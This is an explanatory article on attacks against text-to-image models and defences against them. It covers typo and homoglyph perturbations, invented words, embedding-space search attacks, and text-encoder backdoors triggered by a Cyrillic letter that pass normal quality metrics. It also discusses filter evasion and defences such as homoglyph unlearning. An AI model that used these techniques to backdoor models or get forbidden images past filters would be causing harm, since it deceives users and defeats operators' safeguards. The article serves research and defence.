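# Security of text-to-image models: prompt manipulation, backdoors and the neglect of robustness

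## How a prompt becomes an image, and where an attacker can step in

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and the image generator in OpenAI's ChatGPT. These models reached the general public in 2022 and have since become ordinary tools for advertising, illustration and jokes. OpenAI counts 4 billion images a week across its products, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

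These systems can also produce pictures that their owner or user never wanted. An attacker can word a request so that a forbidden image gets past the filters, hide a behaviour in a model and upload it for others to download, or plant misleading captions on the web, where developers collect training data. Since 2022, researchers have complained that developers neglected these dangers while image quality improved rapidly. Judging that complaint requires some knowledge of how the systems work, since most attacks target one step between the typed words and the finished picture.

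### One prompt, step by step

When a user types "a boat on a lake" into a commercial product, a language model may rewrite the prompt before it reaches the image generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), a document on the product's risks and safeguards, describes a thinking mode that can search the web and develop a basic prompt before producing the final picture. The boat might become a wooden rowing boat at dawn, with reeds in the foreground. Someone running Stable Diffusion at home has no such step unless they add a rewriting tool.

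Commercial products also have an input filter. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes two checks that run before generation. A language model first refuses requests that conflict with company policy. A separate monitoring model then inspects all text and uploaded images before they reach the generator.

A tokenizer now converts the text into numbers. It cuts the text into tokens (whole words or fragments of words) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. A common word such as "boat" has its own entry, while a misspelling is often split into several fragments. The tokenizer works on the characters' computer codes, so "boat" with a Cyrillic o yields different tokens, although it looks the same to a human reader.

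The text encoder turns the tokens into an embedding, a list of numbers for each token that also reflects the words around it. The first versions of Stable Diffusion use the text network from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The generator then works from the prompt's embedding alone, without access to the words.

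*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the image generator design that Stable Diffusion follows. The generator starts with random noise in a latent, a small grid of numbers that represents the picture in compressed form. With eightfold compression along each side, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels corresponds to a grid of 64 by 64. During training, the generator received the latents of real pictures with noise mixed in and learned to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the system removes part of the predicted noise, feeds the result back in and repeats, and the picture gradually forms over a couple of dozen to a thousand steps.

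A decoder then expands the finished latent into pixels in a single pass, without receiving the prompt. In a commercial product, an output filter comes last. OpenAI's monitoring model, for example, inspects the image and withholds it if it violates policy.

### Why the embedding steers every step

The embedding enters the generator through cross-attention, which determines how much each token influences each patch of the image. Rombach and colleagues write it as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)·V, where the queries Q come from the noisy latent and the keys K and values V come from the text embedding. If a patch's query closely matches the key for "boat", the value for "boat" strongly affects what the network computes for that patch. This happens in several layers of the network at each denoising step.

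Developers usually strengthen the effect. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, showed how to do it with a single network. During training they blanked out the condition (for a text-to-image model, the prompt) at random in some of the examples, so that the network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. At generation time the network makes both predictions at every step and the system combines them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a survey of the field, give the formula for Stable Diffusion:

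ε̃(z, c, t) = ε(z, ∅, t) + α · (ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, ∅, t))

Here z is the latent at step t, c is the prompt's embedding, ∅ is an empty prompt, ε is the predicted noise and α, which is greater than 1, is the guidance scale. (Ho and Salimans use a weight w instead, with α = 1 + w.) The bracket is the difference the prompt makes to the predicted noise. If, for one number in the grid, the network predicts noise of 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.3 with "a boat on a lake", then with α = 7 the system uses 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. Multiplying the difference by seven pushes the picture towards the prompt and away from pictures in general. Stronger guidance gives better individual pictures, but they differ less from one another.

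Because c appears at every step, scaled by the multiplier, an attacker who changes it can influence the whole generation process. If a stray character in the prompt or a tampered encoder gives "a boat on a lake" the embedding of a bird in a tree, every step pulls the image towards the bird. Nothing later in the basic pipeline compares the picture with the original words. An output filter would not catch the substitution either, because it checks for forbidden content.

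### Cosine similarity, CLIP score, FID and attack success rate

Researchers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but this example uses two. If "boat" were (3, 4) and "ship" were (4, 3), the sum would be 12 + 12 = 24 and each length would be 5, so the similarity would be 24/25 = 0.96. If "invoice" were (4, −3), the sum for "boat" and "invoice" would be 12 − 12 = 0, so their similarity would be 0. Attackers use the same measure. Zhang and colleagues describe a search for five extra characters that push the embedding of the altered prompt as far as possible from that of the original.

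CLIP score estimates how well a picture matches its prompt by applying this calculation to the outputs of CLIP's image and text encoders. If the generator also relies on CLIP, a flaw in how CLIP handles a prompt can distort both the picture and the score, so the score may not reveal the error.

Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, ignores the prompt altogether. It takes a large set of generated pictures and a large set of real ones, passes both through an image-recognition network, and compares the two clouds of numbers that come out:

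FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The μ are the averages of the two clouds, the Σ are their covariances (how the numbers spread and vary together), and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Identical clouds give zero, and researchers take a lower value as better quality. The result depends on the recognition network. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, computed FID on features from CLIP instead of Inception, the network FID is named after, so its values can't be compared directly with most others. Ho and Salimans had a more basic concern, that an earlier method, which steered generation with an image classifier, might improve FID simply by fooling classifiers of the kind FID depends on. They developed their classifier-free version partly to avoid that ambiguity.

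A model can beat another on CLIP score but do worse on FID, where lower is better. Among the training variants that Esser and colleagues compared on a set of captioned web images, the one with the highest CLIP score (0.234) had an FID of 147.69, while another had a CLIP score of 0.224 and an FID of 89.91. A developer who reports only one metric can easily miss a failure that the other would show, and neither metric tests the model against an attacker.

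Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's chosen result appears. The rate depends heavily on who or what judges whether the result appeared. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tampered with the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 and used two kinds of automatic judge. For a changed object or style, they trained a classifier to recognise the intended result. For a changed action or a wholly different scene, they asked a visual question-answering model a yes/no question about the picture. Two reported success rates of 90% may therefore measure rather different things.

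### How the designs changed

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has one text encoder, a version of CLIP. Its successor, SDXL, has two CLIP encoders. Stable Diffusion 3 has two CLIP encoders and a third encoder, T5-XXL, a much larger network trained only on text. Chen and colleagues mention HiDream-I1, an open model with four text encoders.

CLIP remains important even in models that add other encoders. Esser and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 to work even when one or more encoders are missing, then removed T5 and asked people to compare its images with those of the full model. The version without T5 won 50% of the comparisons on looks, 46% on following the prompt and 38% on rendering written text. So T5 helps mainly with lettering and with long, detailed prompts, while the image for a short prompt like "a boat on a lake" probably depends mostly on the CLIP encoders. A weakness in CLIP can therefore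 affect a system that also has a far larger encoder. For one kind of backdoor, for example, Chen and colleagues needed to alter only one of the two CLIP encoders to replace a dog with another object.

Stable Diffusion 3 also lets information flow both ways between text tokens and image patches inside the generator, whereas in the older design the text embedding stays fixed while the generator uses it to shape the image. In both designs, the embedding conditions every step.

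A bigger change came in March 2025, when OpenAI moved image generation into GPT-4o, a language model that also processes pictures and sound. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts this design with the earlier DALL·E 3 series and says it lets the generator use everything the language model knows. The design has no separate encoder for an outsider to download and swap. Rewriting a prompt and drawing it are also less distinct steps, and attackers can use uploaded images as well as text.

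Research has not kept pace with this shift. Zhang and colleagues, whose survey covers papers up to June 2024, note that most of the attacks and defences they reviewed were tested on Stable Diffusion. Its weights are open, which makes experiments cheap and repeatable. Because of this reliance on Stable Diffusion, much of what researchers know about attacks comes from designs older than the ones most people now use.

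### Where an attacker can step in

The table follows the path from training to the finished picture.

| Point on the path | What the attacker changes | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pictures or captions that developers will collect (data poisoning) | Before training |
| Text encoder | The weights, so that a trigger in the prompt produces a false embedding (a backdoor) | After training |
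| Image generator | The weights, or a small add-on file such as a LoRA adapter that changes the model's behaviour | After training |
| Prompt rewriter or shared prompt | The text on its way from the user to the encoder | At use |
| Prompt | Characters, words or phrasing | At use |
| Input and output filters | The request or the picture, so that the filters fail to recognise it | At use |

*Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) identifies two common practices that expose the stages in the upper rows of the table to attack. Developers train on huge collections from open sources, which may include poisoned examples, and they publish finished models on platforms such as Hugging Face, where an attacker can post a manipulated copy. The prompt is also vulnerable before it reaches the encoder. Chen and colleagues note that people copy prompts from strangers,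 and that tools for improving prompts can add odd characters that remain in the final text. A backdoor attack involves two of these stages, since someone plants the backdoor after training and someone, perhaps an unwitting user, triggers it later.

Attackers also differ in what they want. Some want the image to be wrong in any way. Some want a particular image in place of the right one, such as a certain brand of coffee in every café scene. Others want content that the safeguards should block, which makes the attack a jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues use "targeted" for jailbreaks, whereas security researchers generally use it for any attack with a chosen result. The victim tends to depend on the goal. In a jailbreak the user attacks the operator, while with a tampered model or a borrowed prompt the attacker deceives the user.

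Attackers also differ in how much of the system they can access. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey, distinguishes three levels. A black-box attacker sees only the finished pictures. A gray-box attacker lacks the weights but can extract the half-finished picture at each denoising step. A white-box attacker has the weights and the code, as anyone does with an open model. One attacker can have different access to different parts. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can retrain one or more text encoders but cannot touch the generator, the decoder or the encoders' original training data. This is a modest requirement, because in open systems the encoder is a separate component that users can replace.

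### Robustness, safety and security

Researchers use the terms "robustness", "safety" and "security" loosely. Zhang and colleagues treat trouble with misspelt prompts as a robustness failure and jailbreaks as a safety failure. Wei and colleagues put backdoors under safety too. The definitions here are stricter. A model is robust if its images follow the meaning of the prompt and irrelevant changes make no difference. It is safe if it does not produce harmful images. It is secure if it remains robust and safe even when someone is trying to make it fail.

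A model can be robust but unsafe. One without filters, for example, might draw a gruesome scene equally well from a correct prompt and a misspelt one. Tolerating typing errors helps ordinary users, but it also helps anyone who misspells a banned word to get it past a filter. A model can also lack robustness without causing harm. Zhang and colleagues report that adding five random characters to a prompt can change the content of the picture considerably. Such a change would be harmless if, for instance, the prompt "a boat on a lake" produced a mountain hut.

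A text-to-image model can be compromised and still seem to work normally, as Chen and colleagues showed by tampering with Stable Diffusion 3. Their trigger was a Cyrillic o in place of a Latin one. In the attack that replaced the whole scene, the trigger worked in 99% of attempts. On ordinary prompts, that model's FID was 25.01, slightly worse than the clean model's 24.46, and its CLIP score was marginally higher. In the attack that changed only the style, the trigger worked in 100% of attempts, and the FID was 24.29, slightly better than the clean model's. A buyer who tested either model with the usual quality measures would have found nothing wrong.

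A low failure rate on a fixed test also does not show that a system is secure. OpenAI tested the full set of safeguards for Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. For the larger of its two models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture and the filters blocked 21.9%. The remaining 1.09% would have shown the user a forbidden picture, compared with 1.41% for the faster model. OpenAI cautions that these prompts are not representative of normal traffic, so failures are rarer for the average user. But a determined attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.09% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an operator may notice a hundred of them, but an attacker also learns from each refusal, and a test with fixed prompts does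 not account for that.

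## Typing errors and look-alike characters

Many prompts contain accidental errors. People mistype words, and a keyboard set to another language can leave a foreign letter in the middle of an English word. Someone reading "a rde ball on green grass" still imagines a red ball, but "rde" and "red" become different tokens, so their embeddings may differ considerably. Attackers can exploit the same small changes, since someone who pastes a borrowed prompt is unlikely to notice them.

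### How much damage a few typos can do

*Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) searched for small errors that would make Stable Diffusion draw the wrong picture. The search allowed three kinds of change. Typos included deleting, swapping or repeating a character. Glyph changes replaced a character with a similar-looking one, as in "a rêd ball 0n green grass". Phonetic changes altered a word's spelling but roughly kept its sound.

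In a black-box search, they removed one word at a time from each prompt and measured how much the pictures changed, to find which words mattered most. They then made five random misspellings of the most important word and kept the one whose pictures differed most from the originals. If the difference was below a set threshold, they went on to the next word. They compared batches of pictures instead of single ones because a diffusion model can produce a different picture each time it runs on the same prompt.

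Gao and colleagues ran the search on 400 prompts: 100 written by ChatGPT, 100 from real users and 200 image captions from two collections. A few edits were usually enough. In one set of captions averaging nine words, fewer than two look-alike characters per caption lowered the CLIP score (the cosine similarity multiplied by 100) from 27.54 to 21.32. Human raters also scored how well the pictures matched the original prompt, and an attack counted as successful if this score dropped by more than one point. Between 70% and 86% of attacks succeeded, depending on the prompts, the kind of change and the method of comparing pictures. The prompts from real users were the hardest to spoil. They also misled DALL·E 2, OpenAI's 2022 model, but only in a handful of illustrated cases.

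An attack can reach an 80% success rate even if far fewer than 80% of typing errors ruin the picture. If one random misspelling in five does, a search that tries five misspellings of a word and keeps the worst will find a harmful one about 67% of the time, and it can move on to another word if it fails. When Gao and colleagues altered important words by hand, many of the prompts still gave correct pictures. They reasonably present this as evidence that their search works, but it also suggests that Stable Diffusion tolerates a good deal of ordinary mistyping.

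*ProTIP* (2024) similarly distinguishes human errors, which are closer to random, from the most harmful change within some limit, which earlier studies looked for. It therefore proposes a way to verify, with statistical guarantees, how likely a model is to withstand random changes. That probability matters more than the worst case for users who mistype a prompt, though not for those facing a deliberate attack.

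### When a changed letter changes the meaning

A misspelling can also turn one word into another. One of Gao and colleagues' examples of a phonetic change turns "a red ball" into "a read ball". Zhang and colleagues question the whole approach, arguing that altering a keyword such as "astronaut" or "horse" changes the meaning of the prompt, and that perhaps the picture should change too. They would prefer to test noise in less important words, such as "helloo" for "hello". The objection is sound for "read", but it seems too broad, because a robust model should still draw a horse when the word is garbled but any reader would recognise it.

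Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *Robustness in Both Domains*. Their unrestricted search turned "bear" into "beer" and "bananas" into "bandanas", and Stable Diffusion correctly drew what the new prompts described. They therefore rejected any change that produced another English word. The rule depends on a dictionary and misses some words ("grass" became "grads"), but it removes the most obvious false alarms.

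Under this rule, they searched for the character changes that moved the text embedding furthest from the original. The search needed access only to the text encoders, and they tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The table shows the CLIP score between the original caption and the resulting picture, first with the ordinary encoders and then with encoders that Abad Rocamora and colleagues had trained to resist such changes.

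| Characters changed | SD 1.5, ordinary | SD 1.5, robust | SDXL, ordinary | SDXL, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 3 | 19.45 | 22.59 | 21.45 | 24.69 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

With the ordinary encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing two characters in the prompt was enough to replace a bear with a footballer and a woman on skis with a lizard. It also raised the share of pictures flagged by the model's content filter from 0.64% to 2.16%, although the search had not aimed at forbidden content.

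### Training an encoder to tolerate noise

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues found no defence against this kind of noise. They suggested fine-tuning CLIP's text encoder on noisy prompts, but warned that this could damage its general abilities. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried it with a method they call LEAF. For each training caption, they try a space in 50 random positions and keep the position that moves the embedding furthest. They then try 50 random characters in that position and keep the one that moves the embedding furthest. They train the encoder to give the altered caption the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean one. Because the embeddings stay close to the old ones, the new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the image generator.

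With two characters changed in the caption, the robust encoders reduced the loss in CLIP score by about a third in both models. On clean captions, they lowered the score by half a point in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a tenth of a point in SDXL.

Zhang and colleagues' warning also proved reasonable. LEAF lowered CLIP's accuracy on a standard image-recognition test from 74.7% to 72.6%. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped the rule against new English words during training, accuracy fell to 65.5%, presumably because an encoder that learns to treat "bear" and "beer" alike loses distinctions it needs.

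A spelling corrector in front of the encoder would be simpler, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers easily broke such correctors.

### Newer models

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL are both old, and results from them may not carry over to newer models. FLUX.1, a later open model, pairs CLIP with T5, according to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025). Noise in the prompt can still reach such a model through CLIP, but how much T5 compensates has to be tested.

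A language model that rewrites the prompt before image generation may also repair the errors in it. The closest evidence comes from text tasks. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026), a study of how to disguise exam questions, found that popular language models often recognise a look-alike character and restore the original. They still missed some characters. Most failed to recognise one variant of the digit 7, for example, that people could read easily. A rewriting step therefore probably removes many accidental errors, but an attacker can test characters until one survives.

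Correcting typos in a prompt is unhelpful when the user wants the error, for example in a shop sign with a deliberately misspelt name. *Imag-Eval* (2026) compared how accurately image models render written text with and without typos in the requested wording. At most levels of difficulty, typos led to substantially larger deviations from the requested text. In 30% of cases, the models wrote a different misspelling from the one in the prompt.

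### One foreign letter in an unimportant word

A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different character code. The Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A look identical in most fonts, but Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to characters, lists them separately as U+0041, U+0391 and U+0410. Attackers have long used homoglyphs to register fake web addresses, and can also use them to trigger backdoors. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) showed that homoglyphs also affect unaltered image models.

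DALL·E 2 responded differently to the prompt "A photo of an actress" when only the "o" in "of" was replaced. With the Latin letter, it drew women of various backgrounds. With a Korean, Indian or Arabic look-alike, it drew women with facial features, clothing and jewellery stereotypical of the matching culture. A Greek A at the start of "A city in bright sunshine" produced cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which resembled Athens. The Scandinavian Å, which an attentive reader might spot, produced cities on the water. None of these replacements changes what the prompt means to a reader.

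A homoglyph in an important word had a cruder effect: it could keep the named object out of the image. When Struppek and colleagues replaced a B in "Big Ben in the rain" with its Cyrillic look-alike, DALL·E 2 drew rainy places without Big Ben. They had to alter both words of "New York" to keep the city out of the image. They point out that a malicious browser plug-in could make such substitutions in every prompt, and the user would conclude that the model was bad.

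Stable Diffusion 1.5 behaved similarly, though the stereotypes were sometimes less clear. To measure the effect, Struppek and colleagues wrote 30 short prompts with a gap, such as "A small # town", about people, buildings and other subjects that vary with culture. They generated pictures with the gap closed and again with a single homoglyph in it. A CLIP model from outside Stable Diffusion 1.5 then compared both sets of pictures with a prompt that named the culture, here "A small Greek town". They call the average relative increase in similarity the Relative Bias:

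Relative Bias = (1/N) · Σᵢ [S(x̃ᵢ, zᵢ) − S(xᵢ, zᵢ)] / S(xᵢ, zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the prompt that names the culture, xᵢ is the picture without the homoglyph, x̃ᵢ is the picture with it, S is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a picture and the prompt, and N is the number of prompts. If the similarity to "A small Greek town" rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the Relative Bias for that prompt is (0.30 − 0.20)/0.20 = 50%. If a second prompt shows no change, the average for the two prompts is 25%.

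The Greek letter mainly affected prompts about buildings. The Korean letter and one used in African languages strongly affected prompts about people, the Arabic letter affected all three groups of prompts, and the Cyrillic letter had the weakest effect overall. The metric doesn't distinguish a tasteful Greek street from a crude caricature, because both raise the similarity to "Greek". It also measures the effect of a letter standing alone in the sentence, whereas in the striking DALL·E 2 examples the letter is hidden inside a word.

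Struppek and colleagues note that the effect can fade in long, detailed prompts, although using several homoglyphs together can restore some of it. An explicit attribute such as blond hair can also suppress it. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the bias was smaller for most scripts and almost absent for the Cyrillic and African letters, but the Korean letter seemed to have a stronger effect than before. This comparison calls for some caution because version 2.1 uses a text encoder from the same CLIP model that was used to evaluate the results.

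### Tracing the effect to the text encoder

Struppek and colleagues suspected that the text encoder causes foreign characters to change the pictures, and several findings support this. When they plotted CLIP's embeddings of single characters, characters from the same script clustered together. They then subtracted the embedding of a Latin letter from that of a Korean or Arabic one and added the difference to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. The pictures changed in much the same way as when the prompt itself contained a foreign letter.

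They also ran the Word Embedding Association Test, which researchers adapted from a psychological test of implicit associations. It asks whether one group of words lies closer to one set of attributes than another group does. Here the attributes were letters, and the words were names such as "Washington" and "American" on one side and "Athens" and "Greek" on the other. For each word w, the test computes

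s(w) = average similarity to the Latin letters − average similarity to the Greek letters

If "Washington" had similarities of 0.70 and 0.65, its score would be 0.05. If "Athens" had 0.60 and 0.70, its score would be −0.10. The effect size d is the average score of the Western words minus that of the Greek words, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. When the two groups are the same size, d cannot exceed 2.

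For the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, d was 1.86 for Cyrillic, 1.81 for Greek and for Arabic, 1.61 for Korean and 1.07 for the African letters. All five were statistically significant. Struppek and colleagues think the value for the African letters is lower because other languages use some of the same letters. For a multilingual version of CLIP, trained on text in about a hundred languages, the values ranged from −0.46 to 0.40 and none was significant. They conclude that training on many languages might reduce the bias, compared with training mainly on English text that contains only occasional foreign characters or words.

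Gao and colleagues attribute more of the damage from typos to the image generator. They compared searches that only pushed the text embedding away from the original with searches that changed the pictures while keeping the embedding close. For the same loss of text similarity, the second kind damaged the picture more. They conclude that the diffusion process is itself vulnerable. However, their measure of text similarity uses a single summary vector for the whole prompt, while Stable Diffusion's generator receives a vector for every token. A typo could leave the summary vector almost unchanged and still alter the token vectors, so the encoder may also be responsible for some of this damage. For homoglyphs, the experiment with added embeddings is more direct evidence, and it suggests that the encoder is responsible.

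### Homoglyph unlearning

If the encoder causes the problem, a developer can repair the encoder and leave the generator alone. Struppek and colleagues call their repair homoglyph unlearning. They make two copies of the trained encoder, freeze one (E) as a teacher and train the other (E′) to minimise

L = −avg S(E(z), E′(z)) − Σₕ avg S(E(z′), E′(z′ with h))

The first term trains the new encoder to give ordinary prompts z the same embeddings as before. For each homoglyph h, the second term trains it to give a prompt containing h the embedding that the teacher gives the all-Latin version z′. LEAF uses the same principle against random characters. Struppek and colleagues needed only 500 training steps for five look-alikes of the letter o.

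The unlearning removed almost all of the measured bias for the five characters, though a little remained for the African one. FID rose only from 17.05 to 17.22, so image quality barely declined. However, FID ignores the prompt, and this test used English captions, so it does not show how the new encoder handles Greek prompts, where the omicron is an ordinary letter. The unlearning also covered only five characters, while Unicode 15 contains 149,186 from 161 scripts. Most of these do not look like Latin letters, but an attacker needs only one look-alike that the developer left out.

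### Blocking, mapping and multilingual training

A developer could instead filter prompts before they reach the encoder, by rejecting any that contain non-Latin letters or by replacing each look-alike with its Latin counterpart. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of similar tricks in program code, notes that the Unicode Consortium publishes a table of such pairs. Unicode's routine clean-up, known as normalisation, is not enough. *Data interference* (2025) explains that it combines or splits characters that the standard treats as equivalent, such as an accented letter and the same letter followed by a separate accent. Normalisation leaves a Cyrillic o and a Latin o unchanged because they are not equivalent in this sense.

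Filtering and mapping take little computation and require no access to the model, but they disadvantage people who write in other scripts. Struppek and colleagues object that these users could no longer enter the names of places, dishes or people that have no established Latin spelling. Mapping can also corrupt such a name by changing only the few letters that have Latin look-alikes.

A narrower rule would convert a character only if the word around it mixes two scripts. This would protect a word written entirely in Cyrillic and still catch a Cyrillic o in "of". But some writers mix scripts innocently, and their text is hard to correct. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) covers Uzbek, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic. Its test set contains 359 cases of look-alike confusion that came from text-recognition software rather than an attacker. A general language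 model did poorly on strings such as "LMS.TUIT.UZ", which provide no context, and tended to "correct" them wrongly.

Multilingual training is the most attractive option in principle, because it addresses the cause and makes the system more useful to the people blocking would exclude. It is also the most expensive, because a newly trained encoder produces different embeddings and developers would have to retrain or at least adapt the image generator. There is also less evidence for it, since Struppek and colleagues tested the multilingual encoder's text embeddings but did not generate images with it. For a model already in use, unlearning the most likely homoglyphs seems the better short-term fix, and multilingual training makes more sense for the next model.

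### When the user types the character on purpose

A user who has learned that a Greek A brings out Greek architecture might deliberately type one in the prompt "A city in bright sunshine". This is not an attack, because the user gets the intended picture and nobody is deceived. It would be an attack if a prompt-improvement tool inserted the same letter without telling the user. The prompt and the picture could be identical in both situations, so a filter that examines only those cannot distinguish the two cases.

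Struppek and colleagues ask whether this behaviour might be useful. The models default to Western imagery anyway, they argue, and a letter from the user's own script offers a way to avoid it. When they asked DALL·E 2 for "A photo of a flag" in Latin letters, it tended to draw American flags, and with a Greek A it drew Greek ones. Unlearning would give the Greek A the same embedding as the Latin one. That would remove the stereotype attached to the foreign letter but leave the one attached to the Latin alphabet, so the American flags would return.

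Still, this is better described as a bias that some users can turn to their advantage than as "correct behaviour". A Greek reader would understand "A city" the same way whether it begins with a Latin or a Greek A, so the model is responding to something that is not part of the meaning. The response is also unreliable. The letter ọ appears in both Vietnamese and several African languages, and it brought out Vietnamese features in DALL·E 2 but African ones in Stable Diffusion. A Vietnamese user who typed it to see familiar surroundings could therefore get African scenes instead.

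These users would lose little if developers removed it, because they can name the culture they want. *Navigating Cultural Chasms* (2023) used a search to find strings of characters from various alphabets that brought out a culture as strongly as possible. By one measure of whether the pictures matched the right nation, the strings did as well as an English adjective for the nation, scoring 100% for Chinese and Hindi but only 50% for Russian.

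Sometimes an unusual character or spelling is part of what the user means, as in a village's name in its own script or the misspelt name on the shop sign. An encoder trained to treat every oddity as noise might get these wrong, and a filter that silently replaces characters certainly could. As a milder alternative to blocking, Struppek and colleagues mention telling the user that the prompt contains a non-Latin character. The user in Athens could then keep the Greek A, and someone who had copied the prompt from a stranger could delete it.

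## Invented words and prompts found by search

An adversarial prompt is one that someone has built or searched for to make a model produce a picture that does not match what the text appears to say. It differs from a typing error, which is accidental, and from a backdoor, which requires tampering with the model. It is a jailbreak only if it also defeats a safeguard, which most of the prompts discussed here do not. For example, some turn a bicycle into a robot, and others produce birds from a phrase with no known meaning.

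### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL·E 2

DALL·E 2 often produced gibberish when asked for a picture with words in it. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, noticed that some of this gibberish worked as a prompt. They asked for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", copied the words from the picture and typed them back in. "Vicootes" produced vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They concluded that the model seemed to have developed its own vocabulary.

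Some of these phrases were much more reliable than others. One that supposedly meant bugs produced bugs and pests in about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. The bird phrase was more consistent, although it sometimes produced flying insects when Daras and Dimakis asked for a particular style. Joining the two phrases with "eating" produced birds eating bugs in only some of the pictures. Daras and Dimakis acknowledge that other strings gave random pictures and that finding a robust one took a lot of experimentation.

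Chance could easily produce such results, because anyone who tries many strings and keeps those that produce something recognisable will end up with a list that looks like a vocabulary. Daras and Dimakis also interpreted their results generously. When words from a picture about vegetables produced birds, they suggested that the farmers might be discussing birds that interfere with their crops.

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, tried to repeat another of their examples, in which gibberish from a picture of two whales talking about food had produced seafood. According to IFLScience's *Text to Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language Researcher Claims*, Hilton got the string "Evve waeles", which looked like either nonsense or a garbled "whales". Adding "3D render" to other phrases changed what they produced. HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* reports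 that Hilton rejected the idea of a secret language outright, but found that the bird phrase returned birds every time.

### Words built from familiar fragments

Daras and Dimakis conjectured that CLIP's text encoder gives the bird phrase an embedding close to that of "bird", but did not suggest why. Millière (2022) offered a reason in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*. "Apoploe" shares some tokens with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of two bird families. The phrase may produce birds at least partly because the encoder learned to associate those word fragments with birds.

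Millière deliberately built the word "uccoisegeljaros" from parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, and DALL·E 2 drew birds when prompted with it. The same method worked for rabbits, cliffs, planes and several other subjects. It also worked when the parts did not match the tokenizer's fragments, which suggests that a looser resemblance in spelling can be enough.

Some invented words contained no meaningful part of any real word. "Woldenbüchel" produced what looked like a German or Austrian village, and made-up Latin species names produced living things. These results are hard to call failures, since a human illustrator would probably draw a German village for "Woldenbüchel" too. The multilingual words are harder to understand, but Millière notes that someone who knew the languages could often work out their meaning.

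It seems more likely that the model applied what it had learned from captions in several languages to similar strings than that it had a hidden vocabulary. Millière's evidence is a set of sample pictures without success rates, so it shows that invented words can work but not how often. Both papers raise the concern that such words could get past filters that look for banned terms.

### Searching with the text encoder alone

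A program can search for harmful changes to a prompt much faster than a person can. Zhang and colleagues divide the design of such an attack into three choices: the objective, which defines what should go wrong; the changes permitted to the prompt; and the method for searching among them.

Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, chose an objective that requires no pictures at all:

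minimise cos(τ(x), τ(x′))

Here x is the original prompt, x′ is the altered one, and τ is CLIP's text encoder. The search pushes the two embeddings apart, on the assumption that this will also change the image. It could add only one five-character "word" to the prompt.

The 95 printable characters on an English keyboard can form about 7.7 billion five-character words, so trying them all is impractical. Zhuang and colleagues compared three search methods. A greedy search picks the characters that reduce the similarity most. A genetic algorithm keeps a group of candidates and repeatedly mutates them to find better ones. Projected gradient descent uses the encoder's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the similarity. The genetic algorithm ran for 50 generations of 20 candidates, or about a thousand passes through the text encoder. An earlier attack needed 10,000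 queries to the image model for a single prompt.

They tested the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 prompts and ten pictures per prompt. The average CLIP score was 0.277 for the original prompts. It fell to 0.255 with the greedy search, 0.226 with gradient descent and 0.203 with the genetic algorithm. Five random characters lowered it only to 0.271. The damage therefore came from the search, although Zhang and colleagues describe the characters in this attack as random.

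In one example, adding a five-character string beginning with E to the prompt turned a black bicycle against a brick wall into something like a robot. Zhuang and colleagues wondered whether the model had associated "wall" and "E" with the film *WALL-E*. But adding a plain "E" or "WALLE" did not remove the bicycle, and writing "wall-E" only occasionally produced a robot. The film may have influenced the picture, but it doesn't explain why the full string worked so much better.

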